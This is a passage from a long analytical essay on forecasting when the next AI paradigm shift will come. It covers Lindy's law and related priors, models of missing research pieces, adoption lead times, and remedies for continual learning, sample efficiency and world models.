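A fair test would choose lists by a rule that ignores how they turned out. It could take every paper at a major conference in a given year that names a limitation of deep learning and proposes a way around it. That would include the forgotten lists, so the successes could be counted as a share of all the lists. Scorers could also read the lists with dates and names removed, although anyone who knows the field would recognize some of them.

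For new lists, the forecaster would have to say what a system must do for each gap to count as closed, by what date, and with how much help. The amount of help matters, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. She would also have to name the remedy narrowly enough to exclude what her rivals expect; "reinforcement learning or evolutionary search or something else" would be too broad. Someone else would write a comparison list of weaknesses that nobody considers important, to show how many gaps close simply because models are improving at everything. For each item, the forecaster would give the probability that the gap will close and a separate probability that the next paradigm shift will close it, using a definition of "shift" that both sides accept.

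Part of such a test already exists. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing long programs reliably with little human help. The bet does not cover which methods would make the tasks possible, so neither outcome would show whether people can predict from a gap what will close it.

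## When the next shift would come

A forecaster can correctly identify a gap, and even its remedy, without knowing when the remedy will arrive. Bahdanau and his colleagues diagnosed and fixed the bottleneck in neural translation in a single paper. Hochreiter described vanishing gradients in 1991, and the LSTM followed six years later. Seventeen years passed between Minsky and Papert's proof and the paper that showed how well backpropagation could train hidden layers. Their proof was the most rigorous of these diagnoses but took the longest to answer, so a rigorous diagnosis doesn't guarantee a quick remedy.

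### Estimating the wait from a paradigm's age

One possible way to predict when the next shift will come is from the age of the present paradigm. Scott Alexander (2026) does this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects a change as big as the transformer in about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects a change as big as that in 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

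Alexander is using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted longer will tend to last longer still. In the version that produces his numbers, a paradigm that has lasted t years has a probability of

t / (t + s)

of lasting at least s more. This equals one half when s = t, so the median wait is nine years. It equals three quarters when s = t/3, so there is a 25% chance of a shift within three years. There is also a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 3t, or 27 years.

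The formula can hold even if a paradigm does not get sturdier with age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, supposes that something has the same chance k of ending in every year, but nobody knows k, and every value from 0 to some maximum K seems equally likely. For a given k, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−kt). Averaged over all the values of k, it is

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

which is close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. Dividing the value for t + s years by the value for t years gives t/(t + s). Nine years without a replacement are evidence against the high values of k, so the expected wait gets longer although nothing about the paradigm has changed.

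The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 by arguing that an observer should not assume that she is seeing something at a special moment in its life. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this argument works only for an observer who doesn't know the thing's age. Once she knows it, her forecast depends on what she already believed about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined the bets, and all six dogs had died by 2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

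Caves concludes that the formula is the best option only when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale. Alexander largely agrees. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, he recommends Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better. AI research does have some known time scales, such as the two to three years it takes to develop a chip, but they help predict the next shift far less than a dog's typical lifespan helps predict how long it will live.

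The forecaster's starting beliefs matter even if she knows no time scale. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report about the arrival of AGI, Tom Davidson calls it "suspect" to infer that something which has lasted Y years will last about Y more. His basic model, which Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* summarizes, treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and the forecaster chooses the probability for the first trial. Suppose in 2017 she had given a shift a one in ten chance of happening in the first year. After nine years without one, the model gives her a median wait of 18 more years. If she had started at one in two, as Laplace's rule does, the median would be 10.

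### What to measure the age of

Anyone who uses Lindy's law also has to choose a start date. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a blog post about the law, raises this problem with the question "How do you define the thing?" Alexander's list of landmarks since 2010 allows four start dates.

| Landmark on Alexander's list | Year | Median wait from 2026 | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years |
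| Transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Chain of thought | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months |

The intervals between these landmarks are 7, 5 and 2 years. This may be acceleration, or people may just remember recent changes more easily than old ones of the same size. Alexander could reply that he asked only about changes as big as the transformer, but people disagree about which changes those are. Chollet and his colleagues think long written reasoning is about as important as the transformer, and on their view the median wait is two years.

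The working definition of a paradigm shift does not settle the matter either. It makes the transformer the most recent shift, but it dates a shift from when leading systems adopt a method, which for language models was by 2020. That would make the median about six years. The definition also counts four central parts, any of which could be replaced. Suppose that attention has lasted 9 years, pretraining by prediction 8, and small weight changes and frozen weights 40 each. If their fates are independent, the chance that all four survive s more years is

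9/(9 + s) × 8/(8 + s) × (40/(40 + s))²

which falls to one half at about 2.7 years. The same law gives nine years if the forecaster applies it to the recipe as a whole. The parts are probably not independent, since companies chose them to work together, but that only moves the answer somewhere between the two.

Alexander's argument also depends on the fourth premise, that the next shift will close the gap. He moves from a 25% chance of a big enough change within three to five years to a 25% chance of the change that AGI requires. If five gaps were equally likely to be closed next and AGI depended on one in particular, the chance that the next shift would come within that period and close that gap would be only 5%. His estimate does succeed against the people he is answering, because the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm gives them no reason to be confident that AGI is decades away.

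### How many pieces are missing

A paradigm's age has nothing to do with its gaps. To use the gaps, a forecaster can instead guess how many pieces are missing and how long each will take to find. Suppose three are missing and the wait for each is exponential with an average of five years, so researchers have the same chance of finding it in each year they look.

| Event | Average wait | Chance within five years |
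|---|---|---|
| First piece found, if researchers look for all three at once | 1.7 years | 95% |
| All three found, if researchers look for them at once | 9.2 years | 25% |
| All three found, one after another | 15 years | 8% |

With three pieces left to find, discoveries come three times as fast as with one, so the first takes 5/3 years on average. The second then takes 5/2 years and the last takes 5, for a total of about 9.2 years. So one person can say that the next paradigm shift is close and another that AGI is far away, even if they have the same beliefs about the research.

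When people can find the pieces only in order, the total wait follows an Erlang distribution. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated Abram, suggests in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that a model of AGI's arrival could start with a mixture of these distributions. A mixture makes sense because nobody knows how many pieces are missing, and this uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely. If any number from one to five is equally likely, the average wait is still 15 years, but the chance of finishing within five years rises from 8% to 20%, and the chance of needing more than thirty rises from 6% to 10%.

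Benson-Tilsen guessed that there was a 3–10% chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075, but said he had almost no idea how much more understanding it would take. Davidson also tried a model in which reaching AGI takes a sequence of steps. After 50 years of failure, its yearly chance of success was within a factor of about two of the simpler model's, because its only evidence was that AGI had not arrived, which doesn't show whether one step remained or nine.

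Counting the missing pieces is also harder than a list suggests. Benson-Tilsen criticizes the belief that "we just need X", where X might be memory or continual learning. A paper can present something that deserves the name X but is nothing like the full ability people had in mind. His example is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. It produced superhuman chess and Go programs, but he thinks the version in evolution or children's games is much richer. A forecaster who crosses self-play off the list after a success at Go will expect the remaining pieces too soon.

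Benson-Tilsen would also stretch his distribution according to how many people do original research. This adjustment can be large. If a paradigm's age is better measured in years of researchers' work than in calendar years, and the number of researchers grows by 11% a year (Davidson's central assumption), the total work done since 2017 will double in about four and a half years. The median wait is then half of Alexander's nine years. Davidson found a similar effect for AGI. His central estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' years and 15% when he counted computation.

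Benson-Tilsen accepts this kind of argument only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He doubts that they are, because many new researchers work on scaling up or varying existing ideas, and adding people can do little to speed up discoveries that each depend on the one before. The crowding that Lu and colleagues measured also supports this doubt. The growth in computation is therefore a much stronger reason to expect faster progress within the current paradigm than to expect its replacement soon.

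### The rhythm of past changes

Perhaps paradigms come and go at a steady pace. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, a study for *MIT Technology Review*, Hao (2019) tracked the words in abstracts from the AI section of a large online archive from 1993 to November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became less common as "data" and "learning" became more common. Interest in neural networks rose sharply in the early 2010s, and interest in reinforcement learning was growing fast by 2018.

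Hao combined these trends with the longer history of the field. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should follow the same pattern of change, and she inferred that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end".

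Nearly seven years into the decade, deep learning is more dominant than it was in 2019. According to TechTarget, editors at the same magazine presented a list of the most important things in AI in 2026, in which they suggested that large language models might be followed by more large language models.

The 16,625 papers were not strong evidence for the rhythm. As Hao notes, they go back only to 1993, so they cover just the last three of her six reigns. The ten-year spacing comes partly from the method, because anyone who names one leading technique per decade will find a change about every ten years. The categories were also too broad to show the shift under way. The transformer was more than a year old when the data ended, but papers about it would have been counted under neural networks. Hao did better with reinforcement learning, which has since become a major stage of training, though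 as an addition to deep learning. Lindy's law would have given her a better forecast than the rhythm did. Counting from 2012, deep learning was seven years old in 2019, so under the law it had an even chance of lasting until at least 2026.

Shorter histories provide even less evidence. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) counts one major breakthrough, the training of reasoning models, in the 22 months between GPT-4 and o3. Its author thought AGI needed several more, and so found it hard to imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028. But one event is very little evidence about a rate. If breakthroughs arrive at random, one in 22 months is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average interval between four months and about seventy years.

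### From the paper to wide use

A new method also takes time to spread after someone has published it.

| Method | Key paper | Wide adoption | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | 2015–2016, in Google's speech recognition and translation | 18–19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020, in leading language models; 2022, in ChatGPT | 3–5 |
| Training on human feedback | 2017 | 2022, in InstructGPT and ChatGPT | 5 |
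| Chain of thought | 2022 | 2024–2025, in reasoning models | 2–3 |

These figures depend on which paper counts as the key one. If chain of thought began with Ling and his colleagues' work on algebra problems in 2017, it took seven or eight years. But every method in the table took at least two years, so if leading systems adopt a new method in 2028, its key paper has probably already appeared. The table is weaker evidence about a shift in 2031, because two of the four methods took five years or more and the other two may have taken less. Hao notes that many of the techniques of the previous 25 years dated back to the 1950s. Brooks, who predicted that the next big thing would arrive by 2027, was right that its paper was already out.

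Alexander's nine-year figure measures the time from one invention to the next, so it gives a median date of 2035 for the next invention, and wide use would come later. He expects the delay between the two to be short, arguing that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers. The LSTM's history supports his argument, because for much of the long delay before it was widely used, there wasn't enough data or computing power.

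But building computers is only part of the lead time. Engineers also have to find settings that work at each model size, write fast software and integrate the method with the rest of the training process. A method that needs different chips would have to wait for those too. In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch*, one participant describes the software behind a leading model as so entangled that a small improvement in one place can disrupt a dozen others. A transformer replacement that runs on existing chips and fits into existing code could spread within a year or two of a convincing test, while one that changes how weights are stored and served to millions of users would probably take longer.

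### Whether companies will wait for scaling to stall

Alexander thinks leading companies won't risk a new paradigm as long as scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then for progress to continue from the same point at the same rate. If he is right, anyone predicting AI's abilities could ignore paradigm shifts and extend the present trend.

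AlexNet fits the first half of this claim. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 25.8% in 2011, and the best system built on hand-designed features did no better in 2012, so the old approach had stalled when deep learning overtook it. The transformer doesn't fit, because recurrent networks were still improving when researchers replaced them. Google had put a much improved recurrent system into its translation service only months before the transformer paper. The order of events is unclear for reasoning models. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains, though OpenAI may have known earlier.

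A company also has good reasons to switch before a stall. If a new method gave the same results for a tenth of the cost, the first company to adopt it could undercut its competitors or train a much stronger model for the same money. DeepSeek's engineers keep changing how attention works to save computation, without waiting for scaling to fail. A stall would make companies more willing to take risks, but a shift doesn't require one, so the absence of a stall in 2026 is only modest evidence that the next shift is far away.

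Alexander's expectation that progress would resume at the old rate has less support. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so errors fell faster after the switch than they would have with the LSTM. Progress can also stop for a long time. Alexander compares AI to the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, each replacing one that had reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since 1976 because nobody has had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI companies have far stronger incentives than the builders of record-breaking aircraft did, but a good candidate may still not be ready, especially if few people have tested alternatives at large scale. A wait of a few months is possible, but it would be shorter than any lead time in the table.

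### AI systems that help with the research

All these estimates assume that people will keep doing the research at roughly the speed they do now. AI could change that, but the gain depends on how much of the work it speeds up. If AI does a share p of the work a times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/a)

If AI made half the work go ten times as fast, the work as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast, and the 15-year wait for three pieces would fall to about eight years. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast, and the wait would be seven and a half years.

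Two commenters on *What Indicators Should We Watch* disagreed in early 2025 about how much AI would speed up AI research. One gave about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. He argued that much of their work is engineering, which AI can do quickly and cheaply. The other expected a doubling at most. He thought progress depends on choosing the right idea and testing it at full scale, so it is limited by computing power and senior researchers' judgement.

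In the same discussion, one commenter pointed out that on RE-Bench the best models of the time matched professional programmers on tasks of about an hour but did worse on tasks of about three hours. The second commenter answered that no language model had yet produced an innovation of its own. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has since given each side some support. It sped up part of Gemini's training, the kind of engineering gain the first commenter expected, but it works on problems where software can test every proposal. Nobody can test a new paradigm that easily if its advantages appear only at large scale.

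If the next method has already been published, most of the remaining work is engineering: writing fast code, running the method at several sizes and fitting it into an existing system. AI could then shorten the lead time considerably, although full-size tests would still need the same scarce computers. If nobody has had the idea yet, faster engineering helps less, and a forecaster has to use something like Benson-Tilsen's mixture, which relies on guesses about how many ideas are missing and how long each will take.

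## What today's missing pieces predict

Five gaps come up in most arguments about what will follow today's recipe. Models stop learning at release. They need far more practice than people do, and critics doubt that they understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Attention makes them expensive to run on long texts, and they reason through multiple steps mainly by writing the steps out in words. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each gap, founded companies on some of these remedies and predicted dates for a few. But as far as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed, their flagship models of late 2026 still use every central part of the recipe.

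### The case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton in 2025, expects continual learning to come next. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, he writes that the leading companies are instead training models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks that software can check. They expect this to produce general skills, including learning quickly within a session.

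Patel describes the companies' reply to him. A new employee often takes six months to become worth the salary. If a model could hold six months of work in its prompt, in-context learning might replace that experience, and the weights could stay fixed. Six months is about 125 working days, which at 30,000 tokens a day comes to 3.75 million tokens. That isn't an absurd amount of text, since several companies offer prompts of one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. Screenshots and video would use up the space much faster.

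The same article quotes people who think this will be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. *When Memories Get Good* describes an approach that needs no breakthrough and relies on very long prompts, good summaries and detailed documentation.

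Products already work roughly like this. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of 2026, calls continual learning so far "entirely explicit", meaning software stores large collections of text files and inserts some of them into the prompt. The software often inserts the wrong ones. For example, Claude's memory system may connect a question about fruit flies with the user's job search.

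Patel doubts that this approach can go much further, partly because of cost. According to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), he thinks going from 2 million tokens to a billion isn't economically plausible without a new architecture. The text would be 500 times as long, and ordinary attention would have to compare 250,000 times as many pairs of tokens. Memory use grows too. Baseten (2026), a company that runs models for customers, notes that a transformer's stored record of earlier tokens grows in proportion to the text and soon takes up more memory than the weights.

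He also thinks people generalize well partly because they can't store everything and have to compress what they learn. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one plays for a single session and writes notes for the next. No student will play well at the first attempt, however good the notes become. The argument is convincing for the saxophone but less so for office work. An accountant can take over a client using a colleague's handover notes because she already knows accounting, and language models know a great deal of accounting too.

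Patel also argues that laboratories waste a chance to improve their models. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models, even though they are being used in real organizations and making real mistakes. Companies therefore have a strong reason to want continual learning. But they could get part of the benefit by releasing a new model every few months, trained on records of how people used the last one. The weights would still be frozen between releases, and the recipe would stay the same.

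### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to make a released model learn is to keep training it, but new training tends to destroy old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

Suppose a model has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Engineers then train it to output 0 for the input (1, 1). It outputs 1 at first, and because x₁ and x₂ are equal, training lowers both weights equally until w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The new output is right, but the output for (1, 0) has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 would have given the right output for both inputs, but nothing in the new training protected the old one.

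Engineers can prevent much of this forgetting with replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the toy model, alternating between the two items leads to weights of 1 and −1. But replay requires the old data and extra computation. Scaling may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from feedback during deployment, cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a specific cause. When a model trains on new text, some tokens in its vocabulary hardly ever appear. Each training step lowers the scores of those absent tokens slightly, and no step raises them again. The changes should be tiny, but the standard optimizer, Adam, rescales them. Leaving out small corrections, it changes each weight by

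η · m / √v

where m is a running average of the gradient (the derivative ∂L/∂w) and v a running average of its square. If the gradient is steadily 0.1, then m/√v = 0.1/0.1 = 1. If it is steadily 0.0001, the ratio is still 1. A token that the new text never uses can therefore get full-sized changes, always in the same direction.

A one-line change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. The eighth was unstable. Combined with replay, the change removed 80% in one test on Korean text. This is an impressive result for such a small change, and it leaves the rest of the training recipe intact. But the change addresses forgetting caused by missing vocabulary, so it may help less when a model learns a firm's procedures in ordinary English. The largest model tested was also less than a hundredth the size of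 DeepSeek's.

### Putting experience into the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to limit forgetting. Engineers freeze a matrix of weights W, add the product of two thin matrices, BA, to it, and train only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. *Transformer* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

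Adding facts to a model works fairly well in controlled tests. Inc. Russia describes an experiment at Georgia Tech that used fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, which could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers' method, Synapse, uses another language model to write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events, then trains the model being updated on them. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% after a rival method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which an ordinary database search worked better.

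Learning on the job also means learning one thing after another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence. Varied examples did much more than repetition to help the models use a new fact. Later updates sometimes stopped a model from using an earlier fact, although the probabilities it gave still showed traces of it. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve facts that the model still stores.

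*Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) presents a method that uses in-context learning to produce weight updates. The same model acts as a teacher, with a worked example or feedback in its prompt, and as a student, without either. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The model thus learns to behave as if the example or feedback were still in its prompt. According to *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training*, one model learned several skills in sequence this way without losing the earlier ones, which it could not do with ordinary fine-tuning. The makers of GLM-5, a leading open model, used a similar method before its release.

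Hübotter calls self-distillation a new learning paradigm. Under the working definition, it counts as part of a shift only if leading companies use it to keep updating a model's weights after release. Using it before release improves a training stage they already have.

Google's researchers have proposed changing the architecture as well. Their Titans design of December 2024 adds a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads. The memory learns to produce a value v when it receives a key k, both computed from the current token. Leaving out a momentum term, its weights M change by

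M ← (1 − α)M − θ · ∂‖M(k) − v‖²/∂M

where θ is the step size and α controls how quickly old content fades. A token that fits what the memory already holds produces a small error and changes little, while a surprising one changes a lot. The main network stays frozen.

Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, extends this idea to many speeds. Some weights change every few tokens and others only after thousands, so the fast ones can store new details while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. A demonstration model called Hope did somewhat better on language tests than a standard transformer of the same size. Its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek's larger model. The transformer's history shows that a comparison at that size is weak evidence of which design would work best at the size companies use.

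Two projects in November 2026 improved models without training them. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes how GPT-6 Astra fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that the edit affected 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the other project, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself and improved from 57.2% to 63.8% at best. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate as continual learning requires.

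Small companies already sell updates to models' weights. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, retrains open models on feedback from customers' use. Its clients include Harvey, whose system learns the details of contract analysis. Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, trains a team's knowledge into a model's weights. If the leading companies did this with their flagship models, those models would no longer have frozen weights.

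Giving each customer separate weights can be expensive. A chip has to fetch the weights from memory at every step, and it can use one fetch for thousands of users if they share a model. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* puts the efficient number of simultaneous text streams at more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek-V3. A person with a private copy of the full weights might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently. LoRA would avoid most of this expense, because many customers could share the frozen weights.

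Companies also have safety reasons to keep the weights fixed. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single unchanging base model. If the weights changed every day, last month's tests would have been run on a different model, and users might be able to teach the model bad behaviour. Problems like these could delay deployment for years, even if a remedy works in the laboratory.

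### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

If long prompts are enough, companies may never need any of these methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that they can't be enough. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, his examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, playing a million games against itself, and a person spending twenty years in a new career. AlphaZero's weights and the person's synapses change permanently, and what each has learned makes further learning possible.

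Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to imitate another network as that network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, from its clumsy early moves to its expert late ones. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep improving as the original network did, it would have to reproduce the effect of a long series of weight updates using only its activations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the original learning algorithm by searching all possible programs, but a real transformer can only find something that its own layers can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of updates is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm rather than just imitating one.

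The same reasoning applies to human text. A model could imitate what people know, but not the years of learning that led to it. Byrnes accepts that prompts can reproduce small amounts of learning, such as a month of introductory category theory. To show the limit, he proposes training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on the ideas. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices, and for every new token the model has to work through the textbooks again, with the same weights and a limited number of layers.

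One commenter replied that the model could write itself an explanation. Its early layers could quickly take in a well-chosen sentence about matrices, and the stored activations for that sentence would work much like changed weights. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write such sentences. Byrnes answered that these notes only add to the textbook, and that such a model can't learn eigenvectors from any textbook within a single pass through its layers. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026. It trains a second network to produce LoRA weights almost instantly, without a new training run. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as continual learning in his sense.

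As he acknowledges, nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when he wrote. It would be expensive but feasible, which makes his prediction unusually easy to test. One piece of his supporting evidence has since weakened. He wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Genewein and colleagues now list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that proof-checking software can verify. Proving theorems with familiar concepts is compatible with his argument, but if models can do this much without learning in his sense, fewer jobs will need that kind of learning.

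His argument is the best available defence of the second premise for this gap, because it gives a reason why longer prompts should fail. It also supports the family of methods that change weights through a proper learning algorithm, but it doesn't favour Nested Learning over self-distillation or something nobody has tried.

### Was the 2026 forecast right?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With about five weeks of the year left, this looks wrong. In August, Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning worked. Trajectory and similar companies update models for particular customers, but no leading company has announced a flagship model that keeps learning by updating its weights. Notes and long prompts have improved, and because Douglas didn't say what a system must do, a generous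 judge could call that satisfying. The complaints in *Coasean economics of agent swarms* suggest that users would disagree.

Patel predicted in June 2025 that the problem would remain unsolved for the next few years, and so far his timeline has been more accurate than Douglas's. His other claim, that solving the problem requires changing the model's weights, is still untested. If that claim is right and leading systems stop using frozen weights, that will be a paradigm shift under the working definition.

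### Learning from less experience

Patel estimates that models are a millionth as sample efficient as people during training, but any such figure depends on what one counts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager who needs 50 supervised hours to get a driving licence in Florida with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the ratio is about 130,000 to one. That ratio leaves out the sixteen years the teenager had already spent learning to see and move, and it includes many miles that Waymo's cars drove after they could drive well.

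Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks that closing this gap will take new ideas. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, hopes to supply some of the new ideas. His interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, also covers the company's plan for a model that learns from deployment. As a forecast, "the age of research" describes a gap but hardly any method, and it would be hard to prove wrong because companies do research in every period.

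The companies reply that inefficient training doesn't matter much because they pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users notice how quickly a model learns within a session, and that has been improving.

Patel answers that some skills can't be trained this way at any price. Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming allows this, because engineers can copy a software project as often as they like. Ordering from a shop's website doesn't, because the shop would detect and block a thousand automated customers. He thinks this helps explain why models have been slow to learn to use computers. Companies can get around the problem by building copies of popular websites, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to see which decision mattered. If he is right,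 the gap in sample efficiency will remain in fields such as politics and law, unless skills from programming and mathematics carry over to them. He accepts that nobody knows whether they will.

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their argument that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. They want a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

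Sutton also says there that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. This goes beyond the published evidence. The group's 2024 paper in *Nature* dealt mainly with a different problem, in which a network that trains on many tasks gradually loses the ability to learn new ones. Over a sequence of 2,000 image tasks, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% to 77%, about the level of a single-layer network. Continual backprop prevents this decline by repeatedly resetting a few little-used units to random weights, but that doesn't by itself protect what the network learned earlier.

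If leading systems learned mainly from their own experience, with no large stage of text prediction and no frozen weights, they would abandon two central parts of the current recipe. Better sample efficiency alone would not be a paradigm shift, because companies could get it from cleaner data or a better optimizer while keeping the same recipe.

### World models

In June 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a proposal called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". He argued that animals and people can plan because they can predict the results of their actions, and that machines need a world model to do the same. His design has separate modules for perception, prediction, memory, choosing actions and judging how bad a predicted outcome would be.

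The part that has received the most work is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of individual leaves. A JEPA instead turns the present scene x and the future scene y into shorter descriptions, s(x) and s(y), and learns to predict one from the other. Its error is

‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

where P is the predictor and a is an action, if there is one. The network could cheat by giving every scene the same description, which would make the error zero. Designers prevent this in various ways, for example by computing s(y) with a slowly changing copy of the network that the error doesn't adjust directly. To plan, the system tries out possible actions in the predictor and picks the ones whose predicted description comes closest to that of the goal.

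Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It trained the network on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could then control robot arms in laboratories it had not seen, picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere with a success rate of 65 to 80%. This is good evidence that training on video can reduce how much robot data is needed. However, the tasks were short, and Transformer notes that planning with world models is still limited to short, specific tasks. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop this approach.

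In the same month LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik published a broader design, which The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* summarizes. System A learns by observing, as pretraining does, but has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, which reveals causes but takes a huge amount of practice. A controller called System M takes over decisions that human engineers make now about when to observe, when to act and which data to learn from. Dupoux and his colleagues would develop System M through a process like evolution, running millions of simulated lifetimes and keeping the controllers whose agents learn fastest.

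Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that last step. Searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that researchers generally use it to tune a few settings. Even ambitious searches cover a space of about 100 bits, far less than it takes to write down a learning algorithm. System M may therefore have to be simple, or people may have to design most of it.

Other companies accept that world models matter but don't expect them to replace language models. Google DeepMind builds models that generate interactive scenes, which could be used to train conventional agents. Marcus, who wants world models combined with symbolic methods, predicted at the end of 2025 that work on both would increase in 2026. Judging by AMI Labs' funding, he seems to have been right about world models. But he was predicting only how much work would be done, and capsule networks also attracted work without becoming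 the next paradigm.

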